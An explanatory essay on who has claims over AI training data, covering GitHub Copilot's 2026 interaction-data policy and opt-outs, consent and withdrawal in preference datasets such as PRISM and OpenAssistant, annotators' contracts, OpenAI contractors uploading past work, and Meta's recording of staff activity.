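The session data includes prompts, suggestions the user accepts or edits, code around the cursor, comments, file names, repository structure, and ratings. GitHub may share it with Microsoft but not with independent AI companies. According to heise's *Only with opt-out*, GitHub says it filters out passwords, access keys and personal data, and limits access to authorised staff. These filters would remove a customer's email address from a file but leave the firm's method for handling orders.

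GitHub does not train on sessions under its business plans, Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise. Its contracts with those customers forbid it, much as chatbot companies' contracts do.

### Stored code and code in use

GitHub says it does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning code stored on its servers. But Copilot has to read code to make suggestions, so the editor sends it the lines around the cursor and other context. GitHub calls this material "input" in its terms of service and allows itself to train on it, even when it comes from a private repository.

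Suppose Nadia, a programmer at the medical supplies firm in the first example, pays for Copilot Pro herself and has never changed the training setting. She opens the file that handles repeat orders and asks Copilot why some orders disappear. If no exclusion applies, GitHub may train on her question, the answer and the code that Copilot read, but not on files it did not read.

The distinction matters to people who store code on GitHub and never use Copilot, because the new policy doesn't apply to their private code. It helps Nadia's firm much less. GitHub's definition of input includes "code in your workspace", so a session may take in far more than the lines on her screen. Over a year of daily use, the snippets from a small project could add up to most of its code. TechSpot doubts that many developers will find the distinction comforting.

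Opting out also has limits. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, GitHub promises to stop collecting data after a user opts out. In the terms, it also promises to stop using the data, which might keep older sessions out of later training runs. GitHub doesn't promise in either document to remove anything from a model it has already trained.

The opt-out also doesn't cover public repositories. GitHub's terms separately allow GitHub and Microsoft to train on content that users post, and state that this "does not constitute a sale". That wording appears to address one of the contract claims in the lawsuit over public code.

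### Whose setting decides

An organisation on GitHub is a shared workspace, usually for a company or project. GitHub's FAQ on the new policy describes two exclusions that protect paid organisations even when a programmer uses an individual plan.

GitHub does not train on the contents of a paid organisation's repositories, whichever Copilot plan the user has. It also leaves out the interaction data of anyone whose account is a member or outside collaborator of a paid organisation. An outside collaborator can work on particular repositories without belonging to the organisation.

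The organisation's contract overrides the individual's setting. If Nadia's firm is a paid organisation and her account belongs to it, leaving the setting on has no effect. This makes sense because, as Ho (2026) points out in a blog post, an employee can't license the employer's code to Microsoft for training.

The second exclusion is broader than the firm needs. Read literally, it also covers Nadia's hobby projects, even if she would like to share them. GitHub probably accepts this because it can check membership more easily than it can trace code. Copilot also works on files that are not connected to any repository, where the account may be the only clue to who has a claim. Under the broad rule, GitHub loses some data and Nadia loses the choice to share her own projects, but a narrower rule could let the firm's code into a model.

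GitHub's statements don't match exactly. Its announcement excludes "enterprise-owned repositories", while its FAQ refers to any paid organisation. Only the FAQ's wording clearly covers a small firm on one of GitHub's cheaper paid plans.

The exemption in the terms of service is narrower still. It covers people whose use of GitHub falls under a customer agreement or a volume licence, and doesn't mention members or collaborators who pay for their own plan. Someone like Nadia therefore relies on the FAQ. It is unclear whether the FAQ binds GitHub, because the terms and the privacy statement are described as the complete agreement, but the terms also incorporate policies that GitHub publishes on its website.

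### Five situations

GitHub's terms and announcement don't specifically address the following situations, so the results in the last column are inferences. In each, Nadia uses her own Copilot Pro plan and has left training on.

| Situation | What GitHub states | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia has a copy of the firm's code on her laptop, and the firm is a paid organisation | It excludes members' data and the organisation's repositories | No training if she uses the account that belongs to the firm; uncertain if she uses another |
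| The firm keeps its code on its own server and has no GitHub account | The exclusions protect paid organisations | Nadia's setting decides |
| The firm has a free GitHub organisation | It does not train on stored private code, but the exclusions require a paid organisation | Nadia's setting decides for her sessions |
| Nadia has left the firm, which is a paid organisation | It excludes the data of people who are members | Her setting decides for new sessions; uncertain for old ones |
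| Nadia works in a private repository that belongs to her friend Omar's personal account, and Omar has opted out | Each user's opt-out covers that user's inputs and outputs | GitHub may train on Nadia's sessions, including Omar's code |

The first result depends on the account because a copy on a laptop may have lost its link to the firm. Copying a repository with Git normally keeps a record of where it came from, which Copilot could use to recognise the code, but pasting a few files into a new folder loses that record. Nadia's membership then protects the firm only if she signs in with the linked account, not a second, personal one. Ho makes the same point about companies in general, whose protection depends on every developer using the right account.

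A firm that keeps its code off GitHub, perhaps for secrecy, gets less protection than one that pays GitHub to host it, because it has no contract with GitHub and no setting to change. If Nadia happens to be an outside collaborator on an unrelated paid organisation's project, the FAQ's wording would exclude all her data, including her sessions in the firm's code.

Many charities, student groups and young companies use free organisations. *If you don't opt out by Apr 24 GitHub will train*, posted by vmg12, started a long discussion of the policy on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One participant could find only a setting for individual users and asked how to switch training off for a whole organisation. Another asked how to tell whether teammates had opted out. The owner of a free organisation can ask members to opt out, but has no obvious way to check whether they have.

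It is unclear whether Nadia's old sessions in the firm's code could be used for training after she leaves. GitHub may exclude members' sessions from training as they happen, in which case her past sessions would stay excluded. Or it may store them and check membership when it assembles the training data, in which case they could become usable. If she had used a Copilot Business licence from the firm, the firm's contract would have covered those sessions. Some people whose employer manages Copilot reported that the training setting had disappeared from their profile, and one asked what happens to it when they leave. Anyone changing jobs would be wise to check that setting.

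Two definitions in GitHub's terms apply to Omar's repository. "Your Content" excludes other people's underlying work, but "Input" covers any content that a user provides to an AI feature. Nadia's input can therefore include code that Omar wrote, so in effect the rule requires only one party's consent.

Omar can refuse for free, but his refusal covers only his own sessions. To protect his code in Nadia's sessions, he can remove her from the repository or ask her to change her setting. He could also move the repository into a paid organisation, which should bring the first exclusion into effect and protect his code in everyone's sessions.

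### How Claude Code compares

The rule for Claude Code, Anthropic's rival tool, is simpler and depends only on the type of account and the user's own choices. Nadia could expose the firm's code to training through a personal Claude plan even if the firm had a business account. GitHub would exclude the equivalent Copilot session if her account belonged to the firm's paid organisation.

GitHub is well placed to do this because it hosts the code and the lists of who works on it. Anthropic usually sees only the account and whatever Claude Code reads on the programmer's computer. In the cases of a firm outside GitHub, a free organisation and Omar's repository, both companies' rules let the person using the tool decide.

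Opting out is also slightly more effective at GitHub, which lists ratings among the data that its opt-out covers. Anthropic can still train on a session that the user rates, even if the user has opted out.

### GitHub's reasons and Microsoft employees' sessions

GitHub says that real sessions will help its models understand how programmers work, make more accurate and secure suggestions, and catch more bugs before software reaches users. It also calls the change standard industry practice and, according to heise, points to Microsoft, Anthropic and the software company JetBrains. Martin Woodward of GitHub wrote in the Hacker News discussion that the company had not previously trained on customers' usage, but that competing products did.

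The main evidence for the benefit comes from Microsoft employees' sessions, which GitHub had been training on for about a year. GitHub reports "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates (the share of suggestions that programmers keep) in several programming languages. It gives no figures in the announcement, and a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean better code, because people sometimes accept a suggestion and find the bug later. Still, the reported improvement is some evidence that real sessions help. GitHub planned to add its own employees' sessions next.

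Microsoft avoids the main problem in Nadia's case by training on its own employees' sessions, because it generally owns the code they write and can give permission to use it. But the employees have claims too, since a session records their questions, mistakes and working habits. The announcement does not mention whether they could refuse, and even if they could, their consent would be doubtful because their employer was asking.

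GitHub argues that outsiders' sessions would improve its models for a wider range of uses. This is plausible, because a student's first program or a hospital's booking system probably looks quite different from most of Microsoft's work. That is a good reason to want other people's data, but it does less to justify taking the data by default.

### Objections and employers' rules

Developers objected most strongly to being included by default. GitHub's announcement refers to what it may collect "should you decide to participate", and one Hacker News user replied, "You asked if I didn't." Others wrote that they rarely visit GitHub's website and could have missed the banner about the change, although some had also received an email.

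GitHub relies on legitimate interests, not consent, for users in Europe and the UK. Several participants were right that an opt-out isn't valid consent in the EU, but that doesn't address the legal basis GitHub uses. People named in a file that Copilot reads could also object, but like the customer whose complaint ended up in a chatbot, they are unlikely to know that their information was used.

heise reports two more practical complaints. The setting applies to the whole account, so a user can't share one repository and protect another, and some users wanted a discount in return for their data. One Hacker News participant combined these into a proposal that GitHub ask permission for each repository and offer a larger usage allowance in return. Nadia could then share her hobby project and keep the firm's code out. She would still be the one answering for Omar's repository, unless GitHub asked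 only its owner.

Some employers have made their own rules. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* covers code the university owns or sponsors. Staff must use Copilot on that code through the university's Business or Enterprise licences, unless they have turned training off on a personal plan and obtained written approval in advance. The policy closes some gaps in GitHub's rule because it applies wherever the code is stored and whichever account the programmer uses. But the university can't easily see what someone does with a personal plan on their own laptop, so it relies on people following the policy.

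Companies on the business plans can also use a feature called content exclusion, which lets administrators choose sensitive files that Copilot should not read, even to make a suggestion. In September, GitHub extended this to Copilot's app and command-line tool, again only for Business and Enterprise customers (*Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI*, 2026). Nadia's firm could not use it without buying one of those plans.

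## Preference data from annotators and users

When a programmer accepts one of Copilot's suggestions and deletes another, GitHub learns something about what programmers want. AI companies also ask people directly, by having them compare a model's answers. The resulting records often have more claimants than an ordinary chat, because people or companies other than the prompt's author supply the answers and the choice between them.

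### How a preference record is made

A preference record usually consists of a prompt, two or more answers, and somebody's choice between them. In the invented case of the medical supplies firm, the employee wrote the prompt, the chatbot gave two answers, and an annotator ranked the second above the first.

Developers often use such records to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), many datasets assume a Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

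Probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that the annotator chooses A is 50%. If A leads by 2 points, it is 88%. For each record, a program adjusts the reward model to make the annotator's actual choice more probable, and the adjustment is larger when the choice was surprising. If the annotator picks an answer that was 2 points behind, the adjustment to the scores is about seven times as strong as if that answer had been 2 points ahead. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly.

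| Part of the record | Who made it | Who else may have a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user, or an annotator who writes prompts for pay | People named in it; the owner of any pasted text |
| Answers | The company whose model wrote them | Anyone whose details the answers repeat |
| Choice | An annotator, or the user | The annotation firm, which usually owns its workers' output and sells it to the developer |

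A chatbot's answers can matter to third parties as much as the prompts do. If an employee asks a chatbot to draft a reply to a customer and the draft repeats the customer's name and order, deleting the prompt would leave the customer's details in the record.

### Anthropic's comparisons and OpenAssistant

In 2022, Anthropic published a large set of comparisons between answers written by its own models. Paid crowdworkers had judged which answer was more helpful or more harmless. Each entry contains the chosen and rejected texts but no information about the annotator. This protects the annotators' privacy, but it also makes it hard for them to find their own work and ask Anthropic to remove it. It is unclear whether they knew the company would publish their choices.

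The models that wrote the responses in the HH-RLHF dataset are long out of date, but researchers still use the comparisons to train reward models and test new training methods. AIKosh's *Anthropic HH-RLHF*, a page updated in August 2026 on the Indian government's AI data portal, lists the dataset under the permissive MIT licence.

For the OpenAssistant project, the German non-profit LAION ran a website where volunteers wrote prompts, replied as if they were the assistant, and rated or ranked the replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 13,500 volunteers helped build a dataset in 35 languages, submitting 152,867 of its 161,443 messages. They earned points and places on a leaderboard instead of money.

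According to Kilcher and colleagues, the volunteers were "fully informed about contributing to a public dataset". In a survey of 270 of them, over 95% were glad to have taken part, but the survey went out on the project's chat server, so it probably missed people who had lost interest. To protect third parties, the project barred volunteers from revealing private information about other people in their replies. Reviewers could flag messages that did, and moderators checked the flagged messages.

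Several people contributed to each conversation, which was a tree of replies branching from an opening prompt. Deleting a message also deleted every reply below it, so if whoever wrote the opening prompt had it removed, everyone else's work in that conversation was deleted too.

Rankings were also joint work, since at least three volunteers ranked each set of replies and the project merged their rankings. It used ranked pairs, a voting method that counts how many people prefer one reply to another for every pair of replies and gives priority to the largest majorities. Suppose two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. The merged order is A, B, C, because all three put C last and two prefer A to B. If one of the first two withdrew their ranking, A and B would tie, and the project would need another volunteer to settle the order.

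The project ended in 2023, but researchers can still download the data and often compare newer preference datasets with it. According to LAION's privacy policy, in a copy of the website hosted by the Colombian bank Bancolombia, LAION linked each response to a Discord account or a pseudonymous code, so it could find a volunteer's messages on request. Volunteers could withdraw consent and ask for erasure, except where erasure would seriously impair research. LAION would also have to take reasonable steps to tell others who held the data about an erasure request.

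### PRISM and Arena

PRISM has the fullest documentation of the four. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes paying 1,500 crowdworkers £9 an hour to talk to 21 models and rate the answers. Participants held 8,011 conversations in late 2023, many about controversial subjects or their own values. The researchers wanted to know whose preferences a dataset contains, so they linked each rating to a profile with the participant's age, gender, religion, ethnicity, country and a short description of their beliefs.

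That makes PRISM valuable for studying disagreement and for work on models that adapt to individuals, and researchers still use it for both. But it also makes participants easier to identify. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes but acknowledge that a risk remains, since the conversations cover matters such as abortion, workplace disputes and intimate relationships. Some participants may also be among very few from their country, because a country needed only two eligible workers on the recruitment site to have its own study. The dataset's terms forbid attempts to identify anyone.

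People mentioned by participants have less protection. The researchers used software to search participants' writing for phone numbers and email addresses, then checked the 167 flagged pieces by hand and found no personal details. But the software would probably not have flagged a prompt describing a dispute with a named manager, so nobody would have checked it.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is the only one of the four that still collects data. Visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer, and the votes feed a leaderboard that AI companies watch closely. Visitors judge the answers to their own prompts, so no annotator reads someone else's message.

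Arena began as a university project and became a company in 2025, so its volunteers now work for a business without pay. In 2023, it released 33,000 conversations with the prompts, answers, votes and a code for each user. By 2025, Arena warned visitors on its site that it would disclose their conversations to the AI companies concerned and might publish them. It is unclear how a visitor could withdraw a published vote.

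| | Anthropic (2022) | OpenAssistant (2023) | PRISM (2024) | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged the answers | Paid crowdworkers | Volunteers | Paid crowdworkers | Visitors to the site |
| What they were told | Unclear | Their messages would join a public dataset | Researchers would release the data publicly, without names, for research | The site would share conversations with AI companies and might publish them (2025) |
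| What was published about them | Nothing | A code for each author | A code and a detailed profile | A code for each user (2023) |
| Licence | MIT | Permissive | Any use with credit for human text; non-commercial for models' answers | The same split as PRISM (2023) |
| Withdrawal | No obvious route | On request, with an exception for research | By email within 14 days; removal on request later | Unclear |

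### Research consent and commercial licences

In both OpenAssistant and PRISM, what contributors read differs from what the licence allows. LAION's *Terms of Service*, in the Bancolombia copy, limit the use of all text on the site to "scientific purposes", but the OpenAssistant dataset's permissive licence lets a company train a commercial product on it.

PRISM's consent form stated that the researchers would use the data "for research purposes" and release it publicly "for future research", but it did not mention training models. The published terms allow people to use the dataset to develop AI, and the licence for the human-written text permits commercial use. A participant might be happy to help Oxford researchers study opinions about chatbots and still object to a company training a product on a description of their religious beliefs.

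The researchers could have added one sentence to the consent form telling participants that anyone, including companies, could train models on their words. In the researchers' defense, someone who spends an hour rating chatbots could reasonably guess that the ratings might improve chatbots. No university can police every download of a public file, and commercial developers also do a lot of research.

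PRISM's arrangements for withdrawal are better than most. Participants had 14 days to withdraw their data by email, and the researchers later promised to remove entries within 30 days of confirming a person's identity, though they can't remove copies that others have downloaded. As in most piecework, participants who stopped partway through a stage were not paid for it.

### How WildFeedback turned complaints into preferences

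The contributors to these four datasets knew that they were judging answers. WildChat's users had agreed to the publication of their chats, but nobody had asked them to judge anything. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, nevertheless made preference data from their reactions. The team, from Microsoft and several US universities, worked as follows:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4 read 148,715 WildChat conversations that had more than one exchange. It marked messages in which the user seemed satisfied or dissatisfied, such as "thank you" or "revise it".
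2. It summarised what the user wanted, for example short and direct answers.
3. The team took the conversation up to the disappointing answer as the prompt, and the disappointing answer as the rejected one.
4. GPT-4 wrote a new answer that followed the summary, and this became the preferred one.

About 13% of the conversations contained a reaction, and the team produced 20,281 preference records. In a second version, smaller models wrote both answers.

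Users never saw the preferred answer in either version, and in the second they never saw the rejected one either. They had only complained about the chatbot's original answer, and GPT-4 inferred the rest. In a check against human annotators on 50 conversations, 83% of the messages GPT-4 marked as dissatisfied were, but it missed just over half of the dissatisfied messages. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other about which users were dissatisfied.

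Training on users' reactions raised the win rate of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3% to 34.9% on one standard test. The same model reached 32.5% with artificial data, for which GPT-4 wrote and judged the answers without any user's reaction. Qwen 2 did slightly better on that test with the artificial data than with the data from real users. These results suggest that real users' reactions add a modest and somewhat uneven benefit, although Shi and colleagues describe the gains over artificial data as consistent. A developer has a weaker case for using people's reactions without their consent if artificial data works nearly as well.

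### Whether consent to share a chat covers this

WildChat's terms covered research and product development, and preference training fits those purposes fairly well. A user who complained about an answer also wanted a better one, and training future models to give one is close to what they asked for. Someone who complains about a chatbot in a conversation they know is public can reasonably expect developers to notice.

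WildFeedback turns a complaint about one answer into a lasting preference and uses it to shape answers to other people. But a user who writes "make it shorter" may be pasting the text into a form with a word limit. Shi and colleagues say they aim to learn preferences that many users share, and they chose test cases typical of the group each came from. A user with unusual wishes may therefore help to train a model that serves them no better.

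Reactions can also reveal more than the user intended. One sign of satisfaction that GPT-4 looked for was a user sharing personal details with the chatbot. People who confide in a chatbot may accept that others will read what they wrote, but they probably don't think of it as positive feedback.

Users' consent to publication probably covers their own words in WildFeedback, although a more specific question would have been better. Their consent does not cover other people's words. WildFeedback keeps the whole conversation before the disappointing answer, so its prompts average 929 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 186 in Anthropic's dataset. If a user pasted in a colleague's email and complained three messages later, the email became part of the preference record, unless WildChat's cleaning had removed it. In discussing their method's limitations, Shi and colleagues consider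 malicious feedback and the overrepresentation of dissatisfied users, but not consent.

Some companies have different consent rules for feedback than for chats, though not always in the user's favour. Under Public AI's *Terms and Privacy*, the service adds a user's chats to its "Data Flywheel" only if the user explicitly opts in. But anyone who provides feedback grants a perpetual licence to use it to improve the service. If "feedback" includes rating an answer, ratings from a user who has never opted in could still be used to train the model on what people want. Similarly, Anthropic's rules let it train on a whole chat if the user gives a thumbs-down.

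### When the company behind the answers refuses

Even if the user, the annotator and everyone named in the prompt agree, the company whose model wrote the answers may not. OpenAI's March 2023 terms (copy in AboutCode, 2023, a catalogue of software licences) gave users its rights in the answers and let them use the answers for any purpose if they obeyed the terms, which forbade using the answers to develop models that compete with OpenAI. Other leading developers have similar rules.

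Companies forbid rivals to train on their models' answers because a rival could copy much of a model's ability that way, for far less than it costs to build a comparable model from scratch. The companies have a fair interest in preventing this, but they trained their own models on text by many authors whom they never asked. The rule therefore gives them a control over their models' output that they did not give those authors over their writing.

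The PRISM dataset's licence allows any use of the human-written text with credit, but only non-commercial use of the models' answers. Anyone using the data must also obey the rules of the company whose model wrote each answer. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, so one rating exercise may be subject to the rules of four companies.

Suppose a participant in Kenya wants developers to use her ratings to build a model that understands her values better. A commercial developer is allowed to use her prompts but not the answers she rated, and a score of 85 out of 100 is of little use without the answer it refers to. The developer can have another model answer her prompts, but she won't have rated the new answers.

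Developers also often generate new answers in this way because the old ones came from outdated models. Shi and colleagues followed a common practice when they built an artificial dataset for comparison, keeping only the prompts, generating new answers, and having GPT-4 choose between them. GPT-4 replaces the annotator, so no annotator has a claim on the resulting preferences. As *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* points out, such methods move decisions about how models should behave away from the people who contribute data and towards the AI judge and whoever writes its instructions.

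OpenAssistant tried to avoid the problem by having people write the answers. Its guidelines told volunteers not to paste text from ChatGPT, and moderators banned those who did and deleted their contributions. The team also searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues say these measures could not catch everything, and the dataset includes 8,576 messages that the project labels as synthetic.

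The team also trained one model on the volunteers' data mixed with other datasets. These included half of the ShareGPT chats used to train an earlier model, Vicuna, and half of a set of programming exercises generated with an OpenAI model. So a volunteer who had carefully avoided ChatGPT could still have their work mixed with its answers.

In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Alpaca in dataset*, users argued about a similar mixture in another OpenAssistant model. One pointed out that a company without an OpenAI account had never agreed to OpenAI's terms, and that running a finished model is different from using OpenAI's answers to develop one. A member of the OpenAssistant organisation replied that the disputed data made up "an extremely tiny part" of the total.

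The first argument is fairly strong. Since OpenAI passed its rights in the answers to the user, its ban rests mainly on a contract, and a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. The researchers who obtained the answers agreed, but someone who downloads the dataset may not have, unless the dataset's own terms repeat the restriction, as PRISM's do. The argument about quantity is weaker, because a contract that forbids a use doesn't usually permit small amounts of it.

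### What people who supply data and labels say

Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 people who influence AI systems without a contract that clearly covers them. They spoke to three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers, though many participants belonged to more than one of these groups. Each interview lasted about an hour. Two of the team coded the transcripts, and the interviewers checked their interpretations with the participants.

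They judged participation by whether people were informed, had consented, and could influence what happened to their data. Each condition depends on the one before it.

Several participants had not known what their work was for. Fiona, a paid content moderator, did not realise that she was helping to train an AI system. Katie labelled images on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and began to question her work only when she had to tag photographs of border crossings. She later became a campaigner for data workers' rights. Sabrina, an unpaid moderator of an online community, did know that AI companies were training on its discussions, and called herself "a reluctant participant".

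Consent was often a formality. Katie said that most workers on Mechanical Turk skip long consent documents because "time is money". Fiona agreed to her job after seeing sample material and hearing that the work might be "slightly challenging". The company then had her moderate gruesome videos of the war in her home country, which her agreement did not reasonably cover.

Refusing was harder still. Sabrina could keep her future contributions out of training only by leaving a community that mattered to her, and Fiona could not decline particular material. But Falen, a mental health clinician who labels therapy sessions for an AI company, can turn down a session that is too distressing and receive another, and she was positive about the work. Her case suggests that companies can let annotators refuse individual tasks without much disruption.

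The study is small, and Ajmani and colleagues recruited partly through activists' mailing lists and moderators' forums, where people with complaints are easier to find. It shows that these problems occur, but not how common they are. The study also covers several kinds of data work, so only some of the evidence concerns people who compare a model's answers.

### Annotators' contracts and confidentiality

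An annotator's contract usually settles most of what consent would otherwise decide, so an annotator who dislikes a model can't withdraw the rankings that trained it. This is normal in paid work, as a builder can't take back the bricks when the owner changes how a house is used. But a builder can normally see what kind of building it is, while an annotator may not know what kind of model the rankings will train.

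Firms commonly require annotators to sign confidentiality agreements, and may not tell them which AI company ordered the work. There is little public evidence about these contracts, probably in part because the agreements discourage workers from discussing them. For Katie, an annotator who labeled border photographs, knowing the purpose of the work might have been enough. She could have refused it at the start, without needing a right to withdraw her labels later.

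Confidentiality protects third parties. If a customer mentions her diabetes in a complaint, she would not want the annotator who ranks replies to it to tell friends about her condition. AI companies also have a legitimate interest in keeping unreleased models secret.

But a broad duty of silence can harm the same people. If the annotator recognises the customer as a neighbour, they may be the only person who could tell her that an AI company has her letter, but the contract may forbid it. Silence can also isolate workers. Fiona said that she and her colleagues never had a chance to talk to anyone about the videos, and that they had nightmares and suicidal thoughts. She has since set up a support group for former moderators.

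A firm could require annotators to keep secret what they read about other people and learn about unreleased models, while leaving them free to discuss their pay, health and the general nature of their tasks. It could also give them a way to report a record that seems to contain someone's private information. In the example, the annotator would flag the complaint, and the AI company could remove it from the training data before anyone used the ranking.

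## Contractors asked to upload work from past jobs

Annotators usually judge text that somebody else supplies. In January 2026, the technology magazine WIRED reported that OpenAI was asking paid contractors to supply work they had done for past or current employers. OpenAI ran the project with Handshake AI, a firm that recruits skilled workers to produce data for AI companies.

### What OpenAI asked for

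eWeek's *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (2026) describes internal documents and presentations that WIRED had seen. OpenAI wanted actual files, such as Word documents, slides, spreadsheets, images and code repositories, not summaries of them. Each submission paired the original request, such as a manager's instructions, with the work the contractor produced in response. OpenAI also accepted invented examples if they realistically showed how someone would respond at work.

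The reported purpose was to create a "human baseline". OpenAI can give a model the same request and compare the result with what the professional delivered. According to one confidential document, OpenAI was collecting tasks "so we can measure how well AI models perform on those tasks".

Other coverage described the project as training. Outlook Business used the headline *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, although its article quotes the same document about measurement. Storyboard18 also reported that the files would train models to automate white-collar work, but the quoted document mentions only testing.

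A file that OpenAI uses only as a test is easier to withdraw than one used for training. It doesn't change a model's weights, so the company could delete it on request without retraining anything. But that is much less useful to an employer with a secret to protect, because the secret is out as soon as someone at Handshake or OpenAI can open the file.

### How OpenAI tried to keep secrets out

OpenAI told contractors to remove or anonymise personal information, confidential data and "material nonpublic information", such as internal strategy or details of unreleased products. It pointed them to a ChatGPT tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" for advice on what to delete.

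Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told WIRED that OpenAI was placing a lot of trust in contractors to decide what is confidential, and was "putting itself at great risk". Outlook Business reports another warning, that cleaning may miss details embedded in code or structured data. A spreadsheet, for example, can keep a client's name on a hidden sheet. It was unclear what audits or contractual guarantees the two companies relied on.

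GitHub can automatically leave out a paying employer's code because it knows which accounts belong to the employer. OpenAI had no similar record for files from contractors' past jobs. It relied on the contractors' judgement, and because it was paying them to hand over the files, they had some reason to upload them when in doubt.

### A consultant's slide deck

Suppose Marta used to work for a consulting firm, where she wrote a slide deck for a supermarket chain that was losing money on fresh food. The deck contains the chain's sales and costs and quotes a store manager who blamed head office for ordering too much fish. Marta deletes every name and logo, then uploads the deck with the email in which her boss asked for it.

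| Claimant | Claim | What remains after Marta removes the names |
|---|---|---|
| Marta | She wrote the deck | Usually no right to license it, because the firm owns it |
| Consulting firm | Copyright, its methods, and Marta's promise of confidentiality | All three |
| Supermarket chain | Confidential figures | Most of the claim, especially if the figures identify the chain |
| Store manager | Personal data and a remark that could cause trouble at work | Little, unless someone recognises the remark |
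| Marta's boss | Personal data in the email | Little |

Removing names helps the store manager most. If Marta also leaves out the job title and paraphrases the remark, even a colleague would struggle to recognise it.

The chain's figures are harder to disguise. Suppose its sales were £400 million and its costs £388 million. A competitor could match the sales figure to the chain's published accounts. If Marta multiplies every amount by 0.7, the totals become £280 million and £271.6 million, which no longer match the accounts. But the profit margin is still 3%, and the slides on fresh food would still show what share of the stock the chain throws away. If she changes the proportions too, her recommendation may no longer follow from the figures, which would make the deck a poor baseline.

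Removing names from a document does not affect the firm's copyright in it, and the firm's way of analysing waste may itself be a trade secret.

The safest option is for Marta to invent a supermarket. OpenAI allowed this in the January project and later used invented tasks on a large scale. Drecksler (2026), in *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions*, reports that OpenAI and Handshake paid 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers at least $50 an hour to write simulated tasks for occupations from soil science to commercial flying. The project, called Stagecraft, was openly for training, and one contractor described the work as "basically training AI to replace us". Invented tasks take more effort and may be tidier than real ones, but they involve far fewer people who never agreed.

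### What an employee can authorise

The firm owns the deck because Marta wrote it as an employee. Freelancers usually keep the copyright unless a written contract transfers it, but the contract may still require them to keep the work confidential. Like annotators, Handshake's contractors may sign away their own rights in whatever they submit, but they can't sign away a former employer's rights.

Marta's promise of confidentiality is a separate obstacle, because only the firm can release her from it. The firm would probably need the chain's permission to share the chain's figures, because it will have promised to keep them secret.

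US trade secret law could also apply to OpenAI. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because it isn't generally known, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Here too, an AI company's liability depends on whether it had reason to know of a breach of confidence. A company has little reason to expect an employee to paste confidential code into its chatbot unprompted, but OpenAI asked for real files from people's jobs, so it would find it harder to claim it didn't know they might contain secrets. OpenAI's instructions to remove confidential material would count in its favour.

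An employer may find it easier to go after the person who took the information. Law360's *Advisory Co. Says Ex-Worker Stole Client Data Via AI Notes* describes a Colorado complaint in which a business advisory firm alleges that an employee recorded confidential client meetings with an unapproved AI notetaker before leaving for a competitor.

Confidentiality has limits. People are usually allowed to take their skills and general knowledge to a new job, so Marta can explain to OpenAI how supermarkets reduce waste and write a new deck about it. Information that is already public isn't secret. Some agreements are so broad that they cover documents nobody has any reason to hide, such as the agenda of an old staff meeting. Uploading the agenda probably harms no one, but Marta is a poor judge of this when she is being paid for the upload.

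### Meta's recording of its own staff

Employers have much of the authority that Marta lacks, and some have used it to collect training data from their staff. In April 2026, Meta told employees that it was installing software called the Model Capability Initiative on US staff computers. The software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and took occasional snapshots of the screen. According to a memo reported in Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), models struggle with things like dropdown menus, and staff could help "simply by doing their daily work". A spokesperson promised that Meta would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance.

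This was a fairly clear explanation, but at first employees could not opt out. More than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried that it could capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also feared that Meta, which was already planning to lay off 10% of its workforce, would use the data to replace them.

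In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to half an hour at a time. They could also ask to be excluded permanently, though Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request. Later that month, Meta suspended the programme after an engineer found that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations. It was still suspended in September. Meta has indicated that participation would be optional if the programme returned, but has not said whether it trained any models on the data.

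Employees can't easily check whether an employer keeps its promises about how it will use their data. In July, 26 employees sued Meta, alleging that it had used AI and keystroke monitoring to pick people on medical or parental leave for layoffs (Mion 2026, *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*). If the allegation is true and concerns the same monitoring programme, Meta broke its promise.

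People outside Meta also had a stake in the recordings. A snapshot of an employee's screen can include a message from a supplier or a relative, and the employee has to notice it in time to pause the recording. The reported memos addressed only staff.

### Messages from closed start-ups

OpenAI considered buying data from defunct businesses but dropped the idea because it doubted that anyone could fully remove the personal information, according to eWeek's account of the WIRED report. Other AI companies want such data for simulated workplaces, where an AI agent practises tasks like answering email or planning a colleague's birthday. Old messages make the simulation more realistic.

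SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups close down, also helps them license their emails, Slack messages, documents and code. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* reports that it processed nearly 100 deals in a year, for $10,000 to $100,000 each. Landymore's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* puts the total at over $1 million. If the total was not much higher, most deals were near the bottom of the range, and each former employee's messages brought in very little.

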